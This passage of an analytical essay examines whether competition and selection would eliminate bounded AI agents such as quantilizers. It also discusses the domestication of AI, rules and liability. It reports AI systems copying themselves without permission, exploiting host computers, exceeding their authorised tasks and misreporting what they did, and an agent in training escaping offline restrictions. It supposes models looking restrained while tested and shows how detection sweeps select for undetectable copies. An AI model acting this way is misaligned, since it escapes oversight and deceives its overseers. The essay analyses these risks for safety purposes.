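Under indirect competition, the agents came close to the best possible payoff. Under extreme competition, they did no better than agents choosing at random, which would get a payoff of 2.5. Hintze and colleagues conclude that moderate competition helps good decision-making evolve, while too much prevents it.

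The payoff of 2.49 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because in the extreme condition two agents share the same two urns and whatever one gains the other loses. Their payoffs therefore have to average 2.5 over many games, whether they choose well or badly. The number of draws is better evidence, because a single draw is often misleading when the variance is high. The researchers also tested the evolved agents against randomly generated strategies, and under extreme competition the evolved agents chose as badly as the random strategies.

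In these conditions, an agent that took more draws would have risked losing the better urn. A maximiser that allowed for this risk would also decide after one draw. The experiment therefore shows that selection can work against long searches, but not that it works against every agent that maximises its payoff. Such selection is still a problem for a maximiser that has to compare many plans before it acts, since working out how long to search also takes time.

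### Adding quantilizers to these models

None of these models includes a quantilizer. Most of the winners follow a rule that suits their environment, such as overproducing or saving cash. An agent doesn't acquire such a rule just by stopping short of the maximum. Simple extensions of the examples show that a quantilizer would do well in some of these environments and badly in others.

In the market with two firms, suppose human managers choose outputs of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often. A quantilizer with q at 0.6 uses its own profit as its proxy and faces the firm that always produces 6. It picks at random among its best three outputs, 2, 3 and 4, and earns 8.33 on average, whereas a maximiser would earn 9. The rival earns 18 on average in both cases, so the quantilizer trails it by more than a maximiser would. If the quantilizer's designers used its lead over the rival as the proxy instead,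 it would choose higher outputs. With q at 0.2, it would then always produce 6, and both firms would earn nothing.

A quantilizer that manages a firm's cash would eventually go bankrupt too, because any firm with a fixed limit on its reserve does. Suppose human managers set reserve limits from $1 million to $10 million, in steps of $1 million, equally often. At an interest rate of 5%, a quantilizer with q at 0.3 would pick a limit of $2 million, $3 million or $4 million. If it started with a full reserve, it would last about 23 years on average, compared with 21 years for the profit-maximiser.

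Quantilizers can do much better when risks are shared. Suppose people choose the valley and the plateau equally often, and quantilizers rank the valley first because its expected payoff is higher. With q at two-thirds, each quantilizer chooses the valley with probability 0.5 ÷ 2/3, or 75%, and a population with this mixture grows fastest. Imitators, with q at 1, grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation. Quantilizers with q at 0.5 or less always choose the valley and die out, as maximisers do.

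An owner who cared only about growth would therefore choose a q of two-thirds in this environment, which would limit expected harm to just 1.5 times that of ordinary behaviour. This works only if the quantilizers choose independently. If they shared a random seed, as the fishing fleets did, the first wrong choice would wipe them all out.

In a race to act first, a quantilizer may be too slow. With q at 0.1, the simplest kind has to draw and score about ten plans or more before it chooses. A threshold satisficer that accepts any plan in the top half needs only two on average, so it could beat both the quantilizer and a maximiser that examines every plan. But Taylor's limit on expected harm doesn't apply to the satisficer, so selection for speed could replace quantilizers with agents that lack this protection.

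## Who selects AI systems, and for what

Whether selection removes quantilizers depends largely on the people who choose among AI systems. Developers decide which models to train and release, customers decide which ones to use, and governments can ban some of them. If these groups prefer restrained agents, selection could preserve bounded designs.

### Domesticated AI systems

Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can meet Lewontin's three conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit small, undirected changes from a few parents, and nobody plans which of them will survive. AI engineers often make large changes on purpose, and companies borrow one another's ideas, so a new model may inherit features from many unrelated ones.

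Foresight in choosing the survivors matters most. A dog breeder who relies on random mutations can still produce gentle dogs by choosing which ones breed. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems meet the test because people decide which models to develop and release.

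The two philosophers think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". His conditions cover breeding as well as blind selection, but his evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from species that nobody bred. Many dogs, by contrast, are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing.

As Boudry and Friederich point out, domesticated animals aren't always safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Domestication also doesn't favour bounded agents over maximisers. An investment firm acts as a breeder when it tests 100 trading programs and keeps the most profitable one. If that program makes its profits by rigging the market, the firm will keep it unless it checks where the profits come from.

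### Breeders under competition

Hendrycks could answer that competition determines which traits developers select for. A company that insists on restraint may lose its customers to one that doesn't, whatever its managers prefer.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear energy expected competition to erode reactor safety, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced.

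Airline passengers have a reason to care about safety because they are on the plane. A fund's clients, however, may gain when its program rigs the market, while other people bear most of the harm. Nuclear power is closer to the fund's case than air travel is, because an accident can hurt people who never bought the electricity. Boudry attributes the rise in nuclear standards mostly to public fear of radiation. That supports political pressure and regulation more than competition.

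Customers can also push for either more restraint or less. They seem to want it when a lapse would hurt or embarrass them, and to dislike it when it gets in their way. Companies hurried to correct chatbots that encouraged suicide, but Boudry notes that some models then became so cautious that users complained they were boring.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two kinds of scenario, which differ much as domestic animals differ from wild ones. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without such control. They think AI development could move from breeder to ecosystem scenarios.

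In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers several of their objections. One is that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users may breed for traits that its developer tried to remove, such as evading filters. He replies that this is still breeding, but with many breeders, which is how medieval farmers developed their crops, and that differing tastes make it less likely that every lineage will become selfish. This is a fair answer about selfishness, but if most breeders want higher profits or more clicks, their differing tastes won't stop them from favouring agents that optimise harder.

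Another objection is that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may make them harder to control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that don't affect control, such as the taste of milk. Boudry points to chess programs, which became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can write programs and use the internet.

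### Agents that copy themselves

Domestication would end if AI systems began to reproduce without human permission, much as an animal becomes feral when it escapes and breeds on its own. Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fears about that case.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in the host computers to make unauthorised copies. The paper doesn't claim that this is evolution yet. For that, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete over many generations.

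Attempts to remove such agents could make the survivors harder to remove. Suppose a million copies are loose on the internet, and 100 of them have a variation that a detection program can't recognise. Each sweep deletes 99% of the others. The undetectable share rises from 0.01% to 1% after one sweep, 50% after two and 99% after three. The roughly 100 copies left can then multiply into a new population that the program mostly can't detect.

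Boudry accepts that feral agents would be hard to eradicate but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt the feral ones. His forecast is reassuring only as long as the defenders keep up with the feral agents.

Bounded agents would do badly in a feral population. If people would rarely copy a program onto someone else's computer, a quantilizer that imitates them will rarely copy itself there. An agent without this limit leaves more copies, so nearly all the agents in later generations would lack it.

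Boudry and Friederich think an advanced AI system that escaped human control would probably plan its own successors. Planning would make accidental selection for selfishness less likely, but it wouldn't protect bounded designs, because a maximiser that plans ahead has reason to build more maximisers with the same goal.

### Breeding without seeing inside

Developers can't fully inspect what they are selecting, because nobody understands in detail how a large neural network produces its behaviour. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will therefore have to judge evolving systems by their behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find.

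Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing this, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Tests would miss failures this rare in a quantilizer too, so its designers would have to rely on Taylor's proof and on knowing that the program draws its actions as the proof requires. They can check this in a program they wrote by hand, but not easily in a trained network.

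Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* replies that until recently all breeders worked without knowing any genetics, including those who bred dogs for thousands of years. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But they argue that the choice of traits isn't blind just because breeders don't know how a trait works.

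Unlike a potato selected by a breeder, an AI system that understands how developers select models might behave differently when it is being watched. Boudry and Friederich consider this possibility and call the argument for it potentially circular, since a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. That objection is weaker when applied to a maximiser. Even if an agent doesn't value its own survival for its own sake, any goal that extends beyond the test may give it a reason to look restrained during the test, because developers might otherwise change the goal.

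### Developers' conduct in 2026

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this pledge and separated what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do itself. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the risk to society depends on many developers. GovAI reports that Anthropic argues it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

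This is good evidence that competition can weaken a developer's restraint. The company changed the policy because it foresaw what a pause might do to its position, without first having to lose its customers. Foresight worked against a safety commitment here, although Boudry and Friederich offer it as a protection against blind selection. The change may also affect other companies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes critics who ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

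But the pledge restrained the company rather than its agents. A developer that refuses to pause can still train models that stop when told to, so the episode doesn't show that selection favours maximisers.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra bears more directly on agents. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved the release in September because in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. This is similar to a breeder choosing not to breed from a badly behaved dog.

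The tests also suggest why such models arise. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A satisficer isn't lazy in this sense, because it stops only after reaching its aspiration level. But if developers reward every further improvement, training will discourage an agent from stopping at "good enough" as well as from giving up. OpenAI has not yet established what caused the model's lapses, so the link with persistence remains a plausible guess.

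Tests of three earlier models by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, point in the same direction. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 never carried out an unsanctioned attack on a software supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope and went ahead anyway. The figures don't show how often the released products would do this, because GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the models may have noticed that the tasks were simulations. But they are evidence against the claim, which Boudry takes from another writer, that competition is steadily making models better aligned.

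OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its selection for restraint has been uneven. It is also refining the model it held back, so it rejected only one version of that lineage. Testing before release also does nothing about models still in training. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around restrictions that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. People still controlled the process, but they did not act quickly enough to prevent the breach.

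The heads of both companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also joined calls in September for slower AI development. One would expect this from firms that want to slow down only if their rivals do too. A slower pace would give developers more time for testing, but it wouldn't change which agents they prefer.

These episodes concern how well trained models keep to their limits, not whether developers should build satisficers or quantilizers. Best-of-n sampling, the closest method in common use, limits how much more likely any answer becomes. But developers use it to get better answers, and they will probably choose n for that purpose even if a smaller n would be safer.

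### Rules, penalties and cheaper restraint

A collective action problem calls for rules that bind every developer. Suppose two developers can each wait for better safeguards or go ahead. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both go ahead, while a developer that goes ahead alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead. A voluntary promise to wait doesn't change these payoffs, but a fine of more than 2 for going ahead would lead both to wait. If the authorities detect only half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 4.

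The proposals for evolving AI systems are stricter. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports a recommendation that people keep central control of AI reproduction and that this control be "absolute and complete". By the biologists' argument, anything less would select for agents that can escape. But complete control is hard to achieve when anyone can download and copy some models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system's capacity to evolve is great enough to justify such controls. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks.

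Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but distrusts broader appeals to precaution, because blocking a useful technology also does harm. A ban on self-copying would help keep humans in control of which AI systems are selected. It wouldn't protect bounded agents from competition with maximisers, since a maximiser that never copied itself would still be allowed.

Penalties could target maximisers directly. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, maximisers grow by 10% a period. If a regulator removes a fraction d of them each period, their growth factor falls to 1.10 × (1 − d). The table gives the value of d at which they no longer grow faster than each kind of bounded agent.

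| Bounded agent | Growth per period | Maximisers to remove each period | Limit on expected harm, relative to ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 5.005% | 4.54% | 1 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 9.505% | 0.45% | 10 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 9.955% | 0.04% | 100 times |

Bounded agents need less protection from maximisers when they give up less performance. For quantilizers with q at 0.1, a regulator would have to find and remove fewer than one maximiser in 200 each period, about a tenth as many as if the bounded agents were pure imitators. This estimate assumes that the regulator can tell maximisers from quantilizers. If it mistakenly removed quantilizers at the same rate, removals would not protect them. The estimate also assumes that growth is proportional to performance. In a contest where the best plan wins everything, even a small shortfall in performance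 is a large disadvantage, and the regulator would have to remove far more maximisers.

Liability penalises harm instead of design, so it doesn't require anyone to recognise a maximiser. In the worst case for those 1,000 plans, the score minus hidden harm is 500 for the maximiser and 940.5 for the quantilizer with q at 0.1. If owners had to pay for all the harm, the maximiser would grow by 5% a period and the quantilizer by about 9.4%. Quantilizers would then grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 224 periods. The two types would grow equally fast if owners paid for only about a tenth of the harm.

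To hold an owner liable, courts would have to discover the harm and trace it to the agent, which is hard when an agent hides what it has done. Liability also can't deter owners from risking more harm than they could pay for. A firm with $10 million in assets loses the same $10 million whether its program does $10 million of damage or $10 billion. For harms that exceed the owner's assets, the rules would have to apply before anyone switched the agent on.
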